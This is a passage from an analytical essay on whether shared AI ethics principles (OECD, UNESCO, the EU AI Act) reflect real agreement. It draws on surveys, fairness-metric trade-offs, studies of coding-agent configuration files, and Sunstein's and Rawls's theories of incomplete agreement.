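The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, made part of this binding. Article 50 requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duty is almost the same as the OECD's 2019 principle that people should be aware of their interactions with AI, but the law adds a responsible party, some exceptions and a penalty.

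When a bank bases a decision on a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, and the decision seriously harms an applicant, Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Once the rules for such systems take effect, this right will be much firmer than anything in the OECD's text, but it covers fewer cases.

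The legislators clearly drew on the principle documents. The Act's preamble cites the 2019 guidelines of the EU's expert group, and its definition of an AI system repeats most of the OECD's 2023 definition word for word.

The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI is therefore good evidence for the optimistic view. Its content stayed nearly the same from the OECD's principle to the EU's AI Act, and UNESCO included it too. The evidence on explanations is weaker, since the texts differ on who should get one, what it should contain and when a company can refuse. The AI Act shows only how the EU specified the principle, and other governments that endorsed the OECD's text may have had a different duty in mind, or none.

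### What the principles rule out

The shared texts exclude some things, and accepting them wouldn't be much of an agreement if they didn't. A company that passes off its chatbot as a human being breaks both the OECD's and UNESCO's principles. UNESCO also says it should always be possible to assign responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". This rules out making an AI system solely answerable for the harm it does, and so conflicts with the software company Sage's idea of holding AI accountable in a similar way to people.

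UNESCO's clearest exclusions are social scoring and mass surveillance. Gabriela Ramos, its lead spokeswoman on the text, said these technologies "are invasive" and infringe on human rights, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. She did not name any country or company that used them. The clause doesn't define either term, so a government could accept the ban and deny that it covers its own system.

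A 2016 court case is a harder test, because the company involved had a reason to resist transparency. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that his judge had considered a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The company kept the program's weighting of factors a trade secret, so Loomis could not check how it had reached his score. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, as long as they received written warnings about the scores' limitations.

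On a natural reading, this secrecy violates the OECD's 2019 principle, since Loomis was challenging an outcome without access to the logic behind it. The maker could reply that secrecy was "appropriate to the context" of a competitive market. Under the 2024 wording, it could also argue that a fuller explanation was not feasible. The principle does at least leave the company having to justify itself, but it doesn't settle the case.

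### Whether the authors were independent

The argument from varied authors assumes that they reached their lists separately. If most of them took their principles from one earlier list, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

Many of the people behind the AI lists had worked together. Effy Vayena co-wrote both the AI4People framework and the review of 84 documents. Floridi and Cowls, who found the same five principles in the OECD's text, had been AI4People's chair and rapporteur. The framework's other authors include people from IBM, the internet company Naver and the trade association Digital Europe. A company's principles may resemble an academic framework partly because people from industry helped write the framework. Floridi and Cowls disclosed their roles and that Facebook and Google had supported Floridi's work. These ties make their findings less independent of what they were measuring,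 but don't show that the findings were wrong.

The documents also borrowed from each other. In the preamble to their May 2020 draft, UNESCO's experts named the frameworks they had noted, including the OECD's recommendation, the G20's principles and the EU expert group's guidelines. The preamble also listed the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE engineers' treatise and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, three of the six documents that Floridi and Cowls had merged. By June 2021, UNESCO's text referred only generally to existing frameworks. Someone comparing the final text with the OECD's could easily think that the two groups had arrived at the same values independently.

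Defenders can reply that professional consensus normally spreads this way. A cardiologist in Lima and another in Oslo treat a heart attack similarly because they have read the same trials, and the committees that write their guidelines often share members. People still consider this real agreement. Few people had worked on AI ethics by 2018, so several committees naturally appointed the same ones. Organizations could also change what they borrowed, as UNESCO did when it reversed its experts' position on code.

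This reply works if the question is whether the issuers agree. A government that copies a principle and sincerely holds it agrees with the source as much as one that thought of it independently. But people also cite the number of documents as evidence that the principles are correct, or that any society would arrive at them, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the issuers reached the principles independently.

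The comparison with medicine is also imperfect. Doctors will probably notice eventually if a treatment kills patients, however many committees have recommended it, but there is no equivalent test for a poorly chosen ethical principle. Copying a sentence that binds nobody also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that the borrower means it. The changes a borrower makes to the text are better evidence, because somebody had to want them.

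### A survey of users in four countries

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether the principles matter only to a small circle of authors or to other people too. The participants were 829 people paid to take part online: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. The researchers used the eleven principles from the 84-document review and described each in two or three short phrases.

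Each participant imagined one situation: medical treatment, a bank loan application or a university course. They then made eleven choices, each between two AI systems. Every system came with four randomly picked principles. This forced people to make trade-offs, whereas a survey that only asked whether privacy matters would probably have found that nearly everyone thinks it does.

The researchers used the choices to estimate a weight for each principle. In their model, a system's score V is the sum of the weights of its principles, and the probability of choosing system A over system B is e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)). Solidarity was the baseline, with a weight of zero. Privacy had the highest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Sustainability (0.016) did not differ significantly from solidarity.

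These preferences are fairly slight. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other solidarity, the model predicts people would choose privacy about 56% of the time. But the order is similar to that of the 84 documents, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would mean an identical order. Sustainability and solidarity are near the bottom of both lists. This gives some support to the optimistic view, since people other than the drafters seem to have similar priorities.

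The weights also varied with the situation. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine, and justice and fairness came first for loans. German participants did not differ significantly from the overall average on any principle, and Americans differed only in giving trust more weight. Australians cared more about privacy and avoiding harm, while Chinese participants gave both less weight. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a single global framework may not appeal equally to everyone.

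The Chinese result is hard to interpret. Weights in China were lower for almost every principle, which could be because participants cared less about the principles or because they chose less consistently. The researchers' test for differences between countries could not separate these explanations. The Chinese participants also came from a different recruitment platform and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans. The Chinese heading for non-maleficence means roughly "without malice", while the German one means "no harm", and a system can do harm without malice. However, the phrases under the heading were much the same in both languages.

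The researchers also sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, with 47% of participants, showed no clear preference except a small one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members may trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who clicked more or less at random would also show almost no preference.

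Even a perfect survey of this kind would show little about whether the drafters agree. This one started from a merged list, so it could not reveal a principle that the reviewers had missed. Respondents said which product they would prefer for themselves, not what the law should require of everyone, which may be why solidarity did so badly. And people who weigh privacy differently may still agree on what it requires.

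The survey's descriptions were more specific than the principle documents. For transparency, participants read that the source code and the use of data would be public. The OECD doesn't ask for public code, and UNESCO considers sharing code only where there is a serious threat to human rights. The participants were therefore judging one specific version of transparency, and their answers can't show whether the governments that endorsed transparency meant the same thing by it.

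## The case that shared words hide disagreement

Sceptics accept that AI principle documents list much the same values, but deny that this tells us much about what the issuers would do. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, set out the argument in the same year that the review of 84 documents appeared. It has four steps:

1. Words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are essentially contested, which means that people can sincerely and rationally hold conflicting views of what they require.
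2. These views lead to different conduct, and the difference only comes out when somebody applies the principle.
3. A drafting group with many kinds of member has to look for values that all of them can accept, and this pushes it towards abstract wording.
4. So when the members accept the wording, they haven't shown that they agree about what to do.

Mittelstadt calls the result a compromise and warns against mistaking it for a consensus. The argument supports the modest conclusion that signatures on a list of principles are weak evidence of agreement about practice. Mittelstadt also claims that the principles "hide deep political and normative disagreement", which vague wording alone can't establish. Jobin and colleagues had already reported differences of interpretation as one of four divergences, but the documents define too little to provide much evidence of deep disagreement. That evidence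 has to come mainly from how people apply the words.

### Essentially contested concepts

The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which begins with an ordinary dispute. One person says a picture is in oils, and another says it is in tempera. They agree on what counts as an oil painting, so they can settle the matter by examining the paint. If they argue about whether the picture is a work of art, examining the paint won't help, because they disagree about what makes something art.

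Gallie gave several conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. People use such a concept to praise things that have many parts, and they can describe and weigh those parts differently. The concept is also open, meaning that new circumstances can change how people use it. Users know that others dispute their use, and they trace the concept back to an example they all respect. No general rule determines which use is best, though competition between users may improve the concept over time.

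Pennanen (*Essentially Contested Concepts*, 2021) sums up Gallie's claim as saying that these disputes are endless and that reason can't resolve them, yet they are genuine, and the parties are not just talking past each other. Pennanen also finds the claim so obscure that scholars have read it in different ways. Evnine (*Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, 2014), for example, understands the disputes as contests over who owns a historical tradition. On that reading, two parties that both claim to stand for democracy are arguing about which of them is the true heir to something they both admire.

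Fairness fits Gallie's conditions quite well. To call a decision fair is to praise it, and people who disagree about whether a tax or an exam is fair usually know that the other side has reasons. Transparency fits less well, because a regulator could settle most questions about it by listing what a company must disclose. A company that refuses to publish its code may want to protect a trade secret without holding a different view of what transparency means. A confidentiality rule might resolve that conflict of interests even if argument could not.

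Dignity, Mittelstadt's other example, is harder to classify. Jobin and colleagues found that issuers don't define it, and a word is not yet contested if nobody has offered a reading for others to dispute. Karklina (2022), writing about human rights law, repeats the complaint that Gallie's idea has "run wild" beyond his original proposal. She finds it tempting to call dignity essentially contested because doing so relieves people of the pressure to define it. But lawyers want human dignity to be a universal standard, which is difficult if its meaning is permanently open to dispute.

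The claim that the terms are essentially contested is therefore convincing for fairness but doubtful for several other principles. The modest conclusion still holds, because accepting an undefined word reveals little about a person's views, whether or not the word meets Gallie's conditions. Gallie's idea adds a reason to think that some of the disagreement is permanent. A committee can fix a merely vague principle with a better definition, but if the principle is essentially contested, the members will argue about the definition too.

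### Two groups and three measures of fairness

Suppose a bank uses a test to predict which loan applicants will default, and refuses everyone the test flags. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants. If everyone got a loan, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B would default. In each group, the test flags 80% of the people who would default, and 80% of the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
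|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Flagged, and would default | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Share of defaulters the test finds | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of good payers the test flags | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The last row gives the false positive rate. The bank refuses one in five group A applicants who would have repaid their loan, compared with one in 20 in group B. An applicant from group A can correctly complain that the bank is four times as likely to turn away a reliable borrower from that group, and the bank can correctly reply that its refusals are equally well founded for both groups.

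The bank can't fix this by being more careful with the same test, because the first two percentages and the share of defaulters in each group determine the third. Let p be the share of a group who would default, t the share of defaulters that the test finds, and v the share of flags that are correct. Then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × t × (1 − v)/v

In both groups, t and v are 0.8, so the part of the formula after p/(1 − p) comes to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 0.5/0.5 = 1, which gives a false positive rate of 20%. In group B it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which gives 5%.

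If a useful test has the same t and v in both groups, the false positive rates can match only when the groups default equally often or the test never flags a good payer. A better test narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If t and v were both 95%, group A's false positive rate would be 5%, still four times the other group's 1.25%.

The bank could instead insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up something else. If it kept finding 80% of the defaulters in both groups and let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, it would refuse 16 defaulters and 16 good payers in group B, so only half of its refusals there would be justified. If it instead lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept 80% of its refusals there correct, it would catch only 10 of the 50 defaulters in group A and lend to the other 40.

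This conflict is now textbook material. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) has a section titled "The Impossibility Result", which follows one on six definitions of fairness.

An instruction to "be fair" doesn't specify which percentages the bank should equalise. It does rule out refusing everybody in group B, since a bank that did so would fail on all three measures and anyone who endorses fairness could condemn it. Max, in a 2026 paper on AI ethics, argues that a normative concept is useful only if it is definite enough to specify what would satisfy it and what would violate it, and if its users face up to trade-offs. "Be fair" is definite enough to settle that case, but it doesn't help a bank choose between the complaint from group A and the reply to it.

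But people who choose different measures don't always disagree. The same person may care most about false positives in lending, where a mistake denies a reliable person a loan, and about missed cases in cancer screening, where a false alarm may mean only another test. Mittelstadt allows for this, saying that ambiguous principles at best let people fit the requirements to the context. The disagreement that matters for the sceptics' argument is between people who look at the same figures for the same bank and still want different things from the bank.

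### What people take fairness to require

In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) used software to study the vocabulary of 436 English-language documents. The software divided the texts into short segments and grouped words that tended to occur together. Apart from generic phrases, the analysis found three broad kinds of language, which were technical, regulatory, and business. The team then repeated the analysis on documents about particular themes. The terms mapped from the documents on explainable AI were highly technical, with almost no regulatory language. The documents on fairness contained all three kinds of language, much as the whole collection did.

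Gornet and colleagues conclude that fairness has become commonplace in every area of AI ethics, though possibly with several meanings. They are right to say "possibly", because word counts can't show whether the meanings differ. An engineer who writes about fairness and error rates may have a different idea from a lawyer who writes about fairness and rights, or both may be describing the same idea as it applies to their own jobs.

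The counts also depend on the search terms. "Fair" or "fairness" appears in 72% of the documents, but the team's own keywords for fairness matched only 48%. When the team used the 84-document review's keywords for "justice and fairness", they matched 78 documents, or 18%. Business language was less prominent in this smaller set and legal language more so, so even the finding that everyone talks about fairness in the same proportions depends partly on the keywords.

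*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares eight principles from a national committee on AI governance in China with seven requirements from the European Union's expert group. Both lists include fairness. The European group was concerned with people who might suffer because of their gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese committee wanted to upgrade all industries, reduce disparities between regions and prevent data monopolies. A government that subsidised AI in its poorest provinces would advance fairness as the Chinese committee describes it, but the subsidy would have little to do with the European requirement.

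The Chinese committee also opposes discrimination, but asks developers to eliminate it "as much as possible", whereas the Europeans say AI "must" be fair. Fung and Etienne interpret the Chinese principles as ideals to work towards and the European ones as conditions to satisfy from the start. A developer who halved the bias in a hiring system could claim to follow the Chinese principles but would still violate the European ones.

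Much of this difference arises because the two texts address different subjects. A country could both help its poor regions and protect individuals from discrimination, and neither text forbids this. Fung and Etienne recognise this when they argue that people with different moral outlooks often ask different questions, rather than just giving different answers to the same one.

To check a system for fairness, engineers need something more definite than either text. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by the eleven principles of the 84-document review. About 90% of the measures concerned four of these principles: fairness (367), transparency (167), privacy (112) and trust (84).

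Many of the 367 fairness measures are variations on one idea, but some conflict. One of them, demographic parity, compares how often each group receives a particular result. The bank in the example refused 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, so it would fail this test although it passed two others. Rismani and colleagues also found that researchers who propose a measure seldom explain how big a gap between groups should make someone change the system or stop using it, so a company that has chosen its measure must still decide how big a gap is too big.

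Developers also make such choices when they write instructions for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change software. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 files that configure these agents, from 8,893 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They used two language models to find passages that matched any of the eight AI ethics principles that Australia's government published in 2019, and checked samples of the results by hand. About 39% of the files contained at least one matching passage. The researchers then analysed 679 files closely.

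Australia's fairness principle covers inclusion, accessibility and unfair discrimination. Of the 93 files on fairness that Gao and colleagues analysed, 42% dealt with languages and regions, for example with instructions for the agent to make every label translatable. About a third dealt with accommodating users with disabilities and about a third with making accessibility checks routine, with some overlap between the two. None of the 93 dealt with discrimination or bias.

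Gao and colleagues matched the instructions to the principles afterwards, so these developers were not interpreting a text they had signed. The researchers also point out that some of the instructions may simply be good engineering. An agent that edits menus and buttons would naturally get instructions about translation and not about lending. The missing topic therefore shows how much of a broad principle can disappear when people turn it into instructions for one kind of work, not that the developers reject the idea that fairness forbids discrimination. A firm with such files could truthfully report that it had put fairness into practice even if it had never checked for bias.

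### Privacy, accountability and transparency

Privacy, a word used in both European and Chinese guidelines, gives sceptics a better example. According to Fung and Etienne, the European approach protects personal data from both companies and the state, while the Chinese guidelines protect it only from companies and malicious actors and leave the state with full access. Suppose a city combined its residents' health, travel and payment records to predict who might commit a crime. Under the European approach, the city would have to justify this on privacy grounds. Under the Chinese guidelines, as Fung and Etienne describe them, it would not have to unless the records reached a company or a criminal.

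The contrast is probably less sharp than this. European police and intelligence services also have access to some personal data, under legal conditions. Fung and Etienne note that many people consider China's data privacy rules the most comprehensive in Asia, so a company that mishandled customer records could be in trouble in either place. The two readings differ over the state rather than over companies.

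Fung and Etienne attribute the difference to culture. They trace Chinese trust in the state to Confucian respect for the heads of state and family, and European suspicion to the Enlightenment and the experience of totalitarianism. This is a lot to infer from two documents and some opinion surveys. They themselves note that Japan has a similar Confucian heritage but relatively low trust in government, especially since the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The readings of privacy differ whatever the cause, but if recent events matter as much as old traditions, those readings may change faster than the cultural explanation suggests.

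For accountability, the most common principle in the coding files, developers mainly had to choose when a person should step in, and they mostly chose approval beforehand over review afterwards. Of the 95 files on accountability that Gao and colleagues analysed, 60% required the agent to get a person's approval before actions such as deleting something or publishing a change. Only 16% called for a person to review the finished work, and 18% made a person the accountable owner of the contribution.

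The choice matters because approving an action is different from checking its result. Gao and colleagues point out that developers adopt coding assistants mainly to work faster, and that users often write less secure code while believing it is more secure. A developer who clicks "approve" forty times a day may feel in control without catching much. Gao and colleagues also mention Elish's term "moral crumple zone", which describes how people blame a failure on the nearest person, who had little control over it. Requiring a human to approve every step could make that problem worse, even though the rule seems to ensure accountability.

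Responsibility appeared in 60 of the 84 documents, but Rismani and colleagues place it among the seven principles that together account for a tenth of the measures. Perhaps this is because responsibility is an arrangement between people, which researchers can't measure by testing a model's output. That would explain the small number of measures even if everyone agreed on what responsibility means. But with so few measures, two organisations that both endorse responsibility have few common tests to check whether they mean the same thing by it.

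Transparency in the coding files mostly meant that the agent should explain its changes and report failures honestly to developers and maintainers. Few files addressed whether outsiders could tell that AI had done the work, and those that did gave opposite instructions. Of 15 files about crediting AI, six required the agent to remove any sign of its involvement, including one with the rule "Nothing carries AI attribution", while others required a label or a note on each contribution.

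The developers who wrote the six files may still support transparency. A project could hide its use of AI but explain each change in detail, and its maintainers might think that reviewers need the explanation and don't need a credit to the AI. But no project can follow both a rule to disclose AI use and a rule to conceal it, even if the people who wrote those rules sincerely endorse the same principle.

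### Wide membership and abstract wording

Some direct evidence supports Mittelstadt's claim that diverse drafting groups produce abstract texts. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, later called its guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". He thought the group had used rhetoric to gloss over difficult problems such as explainability. His membership makes him a good witness, but he was also a critic of the outcome, and other members may remember the drafting differently. UNESCO's text also became looser in some places after governments discussed it.

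A text that more parties must agree on is not always vaguer. UNESCO's text had to satisfy 193 states, far more than the OECD's, yet it is more definite about when transparency may require sharing code, and it includes a ban on social scoring that the OECD's principles lack. Google didn't have to compromise with anyone outside the company, but it still wrote "appropriate human oversight" without defining "appropriate". An issuer that writes alone may choose vague words because they leave it free to do as it likes.

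*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) hand-codes six international texts, including those of the OECD and UNESCO, a G20 statement and the EU's AI Act. It identifies 75 concepts, of which only 18 appear in all six. UNESCO has more members than the OECD, but its text contains more of the concepts, 49 compared with 39. The AI Act, which is binding, contains the most, with 59. These figures measure how many subjects a text covers, not how specific it is about them, and a concept can be missing from a text without anyone having objected to it. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a text with many parties can contain only the few concepts that everyone already mentions.

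Lack of space doesn't explain abstract wording in general, either. Gornet and colleagues found that about a fifth of their 436 documents were longer than 10,000 words, which is enough space to define fairness.

If drafters choose abstract wording to keep every member's support, that wording may not bring the members closer together. Faveri and Bhasin found that the European Union's regional AI strategy and those of its member countries were well aligned on regulatory and economic goals but diverged on human-centred principles such as diversity and inclusion. They warn that a regional strategy that is too abstract may do little to make national strategies converge. Because their study compares texts, it can't separate the effect of abstraction from the countries' other differences.

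Wide membership is one of several causes of vague wording. The sceptics' conclusion doesn't depend on the cause, because any vague text is poor evidence of agreement. The cause matters more to anyone who hopes to improve the text, since reducing the membership may not be enough. Google's example suggests that smaller groups often write vague principles too.

### Specification and the comparison with medicine

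Defenders of the principles can reply that every general norm needs specification. The law tells drivers to take reasonable care without listing the right speed for every bend in the rain. Drivers and judges work that out case by case, and nobody concludes that drivers disagree about whether to be careful. If the need for specification were a sign of hidden disagreement, no group could ever have agreed on a general rule. Some people go further and argue that vague wording is useful in itself.

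This is a good reply to anyone who objects to general principles as such, but it doesn't address Mittelstadt's concern. He accepts that medicine also starts from broad principles, but argues that it has the means to turn them into definite requirements and AI development doesn't. He gives four contrasts between the two fields.

The first is that medicine has a common aim. Doctors may disagree about what health is, but they are all supposed to promote the patient's health, and the law gives them fiduciary duties to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. A company that builds software for a bank has duties to its shareholders and a contract with the bank, but an applicant the software rejects is neither a shareholder nor a party to the contract. Balancing the interests of the shareholders, the bank and the applicant is more a contest than a joint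 effort.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code of ethics, published in 1847, stressed professional conduct and left doctors to decide what was good for their patients. Later versions gave much more weight to what patients want. Scandals forced some of the changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses in American research, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. When Beauchamp and Childress published their four principles in 1979, doctors could interpret them in light of many existing rules and notorious cases, whereas AI ethics principles were written before most of the cases they will apply to.

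Third, medicine has working methods for applying its principles. Ethics committees consider difficult cases, and professional boards decide what counts as negligence. A doctor treating a patient seldom reasons from "beneficence" and is more likely to follow hospital policy or a similar earlier case. Mittelstadt found that comparable methods for AI existed mainly in universities rather than in companies that ship products. The coding files suggest that developers can write definite rules when they want to, but they did so mostly for things that fit easily into their routine.

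The last contrast is accountability. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a board can take away the doctor's licence. The ACM and the IEEE, the main professional associations in computing, can expel a member, who can still work as a programmer. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only when an organisation builds them into its culture and enforces them.

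Shared principles work a little less well in medicine than the comparison suggests. Mittelstadt acknowledges that medicine's standards haven't entirely prevented negligence, and doctors who accept all four principles still disagree about assisted dying. Medical institutions settle what a doctor in a particular place has to do, while the moral argument continues. That is less than agreement about ethics, but it may be all that a patient or a bank's customer needs. A financial regulator could likewise require lenders to use one measure of fairness without persuading anybody that it is the true one.

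The contrast on accountability has also weakened since 2019, at least in Europe, where the AI Act imposes duties on companies and fines for breaking them. Legislators can provide some of the accountability that the profession lacks, though only for their own territory.

Mittelstadt also argues that widespread support for a principle doesn't justify the particular rule somebody derives from it, even if they specify the principle well. Each step towards the rule involves a new moral choice. A bank that makes its refusals equally reliable in both groups can't defend that policy by citing the 68 documents that endorse justice and fairness, because a competitor that equalises false positive rates could cite the same documents. Each bank would have to explain its choice of measure to the people it turned down.

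## The case for agreeing on vague wording

Some people agree with Mittelstadt that a shared list of vague principles is a compromise, but still think the compromise is worth having. A government that endorses "fairness" without defining it hasn't agreed to much, but it can no longer claim that fairness is not its concern, and critics can cite the endorsement against it. On this view, the agreement's value depends on how the parties use the text after they sign it.

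The main theory behind this position comes from American law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how people who disagree sharply about basic values can share a legal system. He answered that they make incompletely theorised agreements, in which they agree on a conclusion or a form of words but disagree about the reasons for it or its exact meaning. He thought this was normal, since people rarely work out every step from a general theory to a decision.

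### Agreement on cases and agreement on abstractions

Sunstein's term covers two different things. People can agree on a case, or on a narrow rule that settles it, without sharing a theory. Some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think we have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant may contain a medicine. Drivers can agree that the speed limit is 60 miles an hour and that Jones broke it, even if they disagree about what punishment is for.

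People can also agree on an abstraction without agreeing on cases. Sunstein points out that everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people disagree about abortion. He also describes agreements on mid-level principles, where people dispute both the theory and the cases. They may accept that the government can't restrict speech without a clear and present danger, yet disagree about why, and about whether it may stop a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan. The principle gives little help to an official who has to decide about that speech.

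The United States Sentencing Commission shows how agreement on cases can work. Its seven members wrote guidelines that judges could use to look up a sentence, although the members never agreed on what punishment was for. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked them differently. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking detailed changes in sentences to changes in crime. The commission dropped both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

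Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, observes that when people in law disagree about an abstraction, "they move to a level of greater particularity". Drafters of AI principles have often responded to disagreement with more general wording instead. A committee that can't agree whether a person must approve every loan refusal can write a principle that all its members will sign, such as "appropriate human oversight".

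Most entries on the AI lists therefore record agreement on abstract principles. The clearest exception is the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. One company may support it because it builds trust and another because the law requires it, but both would condemn a chatbot that claimed to be human. UNESCO's ban on social scoring is a weaker exception, because the text doesn't define the term.

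### Which of Sunstein's arguments apply to AI principles

Sunstein's seven arguments for incompletely theorised agreements are about agreements on particular cases. Anyone who cites him in defence of AI principles has to show that the arguments also apply to agreements on abstract principles, and several of them do not apply.

Cass Sunstein's most obvious argument is that judges who can't agree on a theory still have to decide who wins, and they can do so if they agree on the outcome of the case. Agreeing on the word "fairness" doesn't settle who wins. He also thinks general theories of something like free speech are too crude for all the values involved, which judges notice only by looking closely at particular disputes. If anything, that counts against a short list of principles, because people can write one without looking at any disputes. And he thinks narrow agreements suit a system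 that has to treat earlier decisions as fixed, but the people who wrote AI principles had few earlier decisions to respect.

Another argument is that when a judge rules narrowly, the people who lose keep their wider beliefs intact. In Sunstein's phrase, they "lose a decision, but not the world". When governments adopt a list of principles, nobody loses anything until somebody applies the list. The loser may then feel cheated, because they understood the words differently when they accepted them.

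Mutual respect is a better argument for the lists. Sunstein thinks people show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments unless they have to. UNESCO's 193 member states could adopt its text without any of them admitting that its view of the state or the individual was wrong, and they probably wouldn't have adopted anything if they had needed to settle that first. Sunstein's argument about people with little time also partly applies, since vague wording saves the drafters time, but whoever applies the principle then has to spend that time working out what it means.

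The most promising argument for vague wording in AI ethics is that an unfinished agreement leaves room for people to change their minds. Sunstein argues that if American lawyers had settled on a complete theory of equality, they would have frozen the law at that moment and made it harder to consider new claims about sex, age or disability. Similarly, a committee that defined human oversight in 2019 might have pictured a clerk checking a credit score and said little about programs that write and change software. Berg (2019) makes a similar argument about politics in general in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*. People who disagree about how to make progress can still use unfinished agreements to make it over time, she argues, as long as they give up on a complete theory of the ideal. But both arguments need somebody to keep making agreements, just as equality law needed courts to keep hearing cases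 in order to develop.

Sunstein was also writing mainly about judges, who must decide quickly and lack a democratic mandate. He sees no taboo against arguing for large theories in democratic politics, and he says such theories played a role in the New Deal and the women's movement. The ministers who adopt AI principles are politicians, so they have less excuse than judges for avoiding arguments about theory.

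### The same principles for different reasons

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a related idea in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987) to explain how a democracy could stay stable when its citizens hold different religious and philosophical beliefs. If citizens tolerate each other only because it suits their interests, they have a modus vivendi, a truce that may end when circumstances change. In an overlapping consensus, they accept the same political principles, each for reasons that come from their own beliefs. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because he wants no church to have power over him. Neither has a reason to abandon religious freedom as soon as their own side gets stronger.

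Sunstein is mostly interested in people who disagree about general principles but agree about cases, whereas he takes Rawls to be more interested in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions. Rawls's citizens share the principles themselves and differ over the reasons for them, so he offers less support for vaguely worded AI principles than this contrast suggests. If the Catholic thought religious freedom meant freedom for Christians only, she and the atheist would share a phrase but have no consensus.

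Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether the AI principle documents amount to an overlapping consensus. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, doesn't think anyone needs to find the true moral theory before deciding how AI should behave. He argues that even people who found it couldn't expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. He looks for principles that people with different beliefs could all endorse, and calls the convergence that Jobin and colleagues reported "promising". But he asks whether the shared terms are "placeholders" that conceal significant disagreement.

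Gabriel thinks the answer depends on what people disagree about. He welcomes disagreement about why principles matter, because in an overlapping consensus people accept the same principles for different reasons. But he thinks the other disagreements that Jobin and colleagues reported, such as those over what the principles mean, raise problems. For example, some people think fairness applies only to processes, so an AI system is fair if it has no harmful bias. Others think it also covers outcomes, including who gains and who loses from the technology. A company that sells an unbiased hiring tool that puts thousands of recruiters out of work has done enough on the narrower view, but perhaps not on the broader one.

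Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. For a consensus, the principles would have to be intercultural and inclusive, and give concrete guidance in a range of situations. People would also have to keep endorsing them after seeing them in practice. UNESCO's members have since achieved some of the wide participation he wanted, at least among governments. Lasting support is harder to achieve, because people can't judge a principle by its results until someone has spelled out what it requires and used it for a while.

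Gabriel sees human rights as a more promising basis for agreement. Some people support them because they think human life is sacred, others because they see a contract between state and citizen, and others because rights have a good record of reducing harm. But he still sees a trade-off between wide support and clear guidance. Rights not to be harmed have wide support, but they only rule out certain actions. Rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance on what to aim for, but fewer people accept them.

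### "Provided no one asks us why"

The best-known story about agreeing without shared reasons concerns the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948 with 48 of the 58 member states in favour and none against. As V. Bradley Lewis of the Catholic University of America tells it, someone asked the French philosopher Jacques Maritain how people with such different beliefs had agreed on a list of rights. Maritain replied that they could agree on the rights, "provided no one asks us why".

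Maritain also introduced UNESCO's 1949 book of replies to its survey on the philosophical basis of human rights. Some scholars later treated the survey as proof that every culture shared the same underlying principles. Goodale calls that conclusion implausible in *Letters to the Contrary*, an edited collection of the survey's records.

The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights Back to the Future* (2018) includes Goodale's account of UNESCO's 1947 survey. That spring, UNESCO sent out 150 to 170 copies and received about 60 replies. A committee of experts wrote a report on the replies for the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration. Most of the commission's members had apparently never heard of the survey, and some were angry about it. The commission voted 8 to 4 not to send the report to member states or use it in the drafting.

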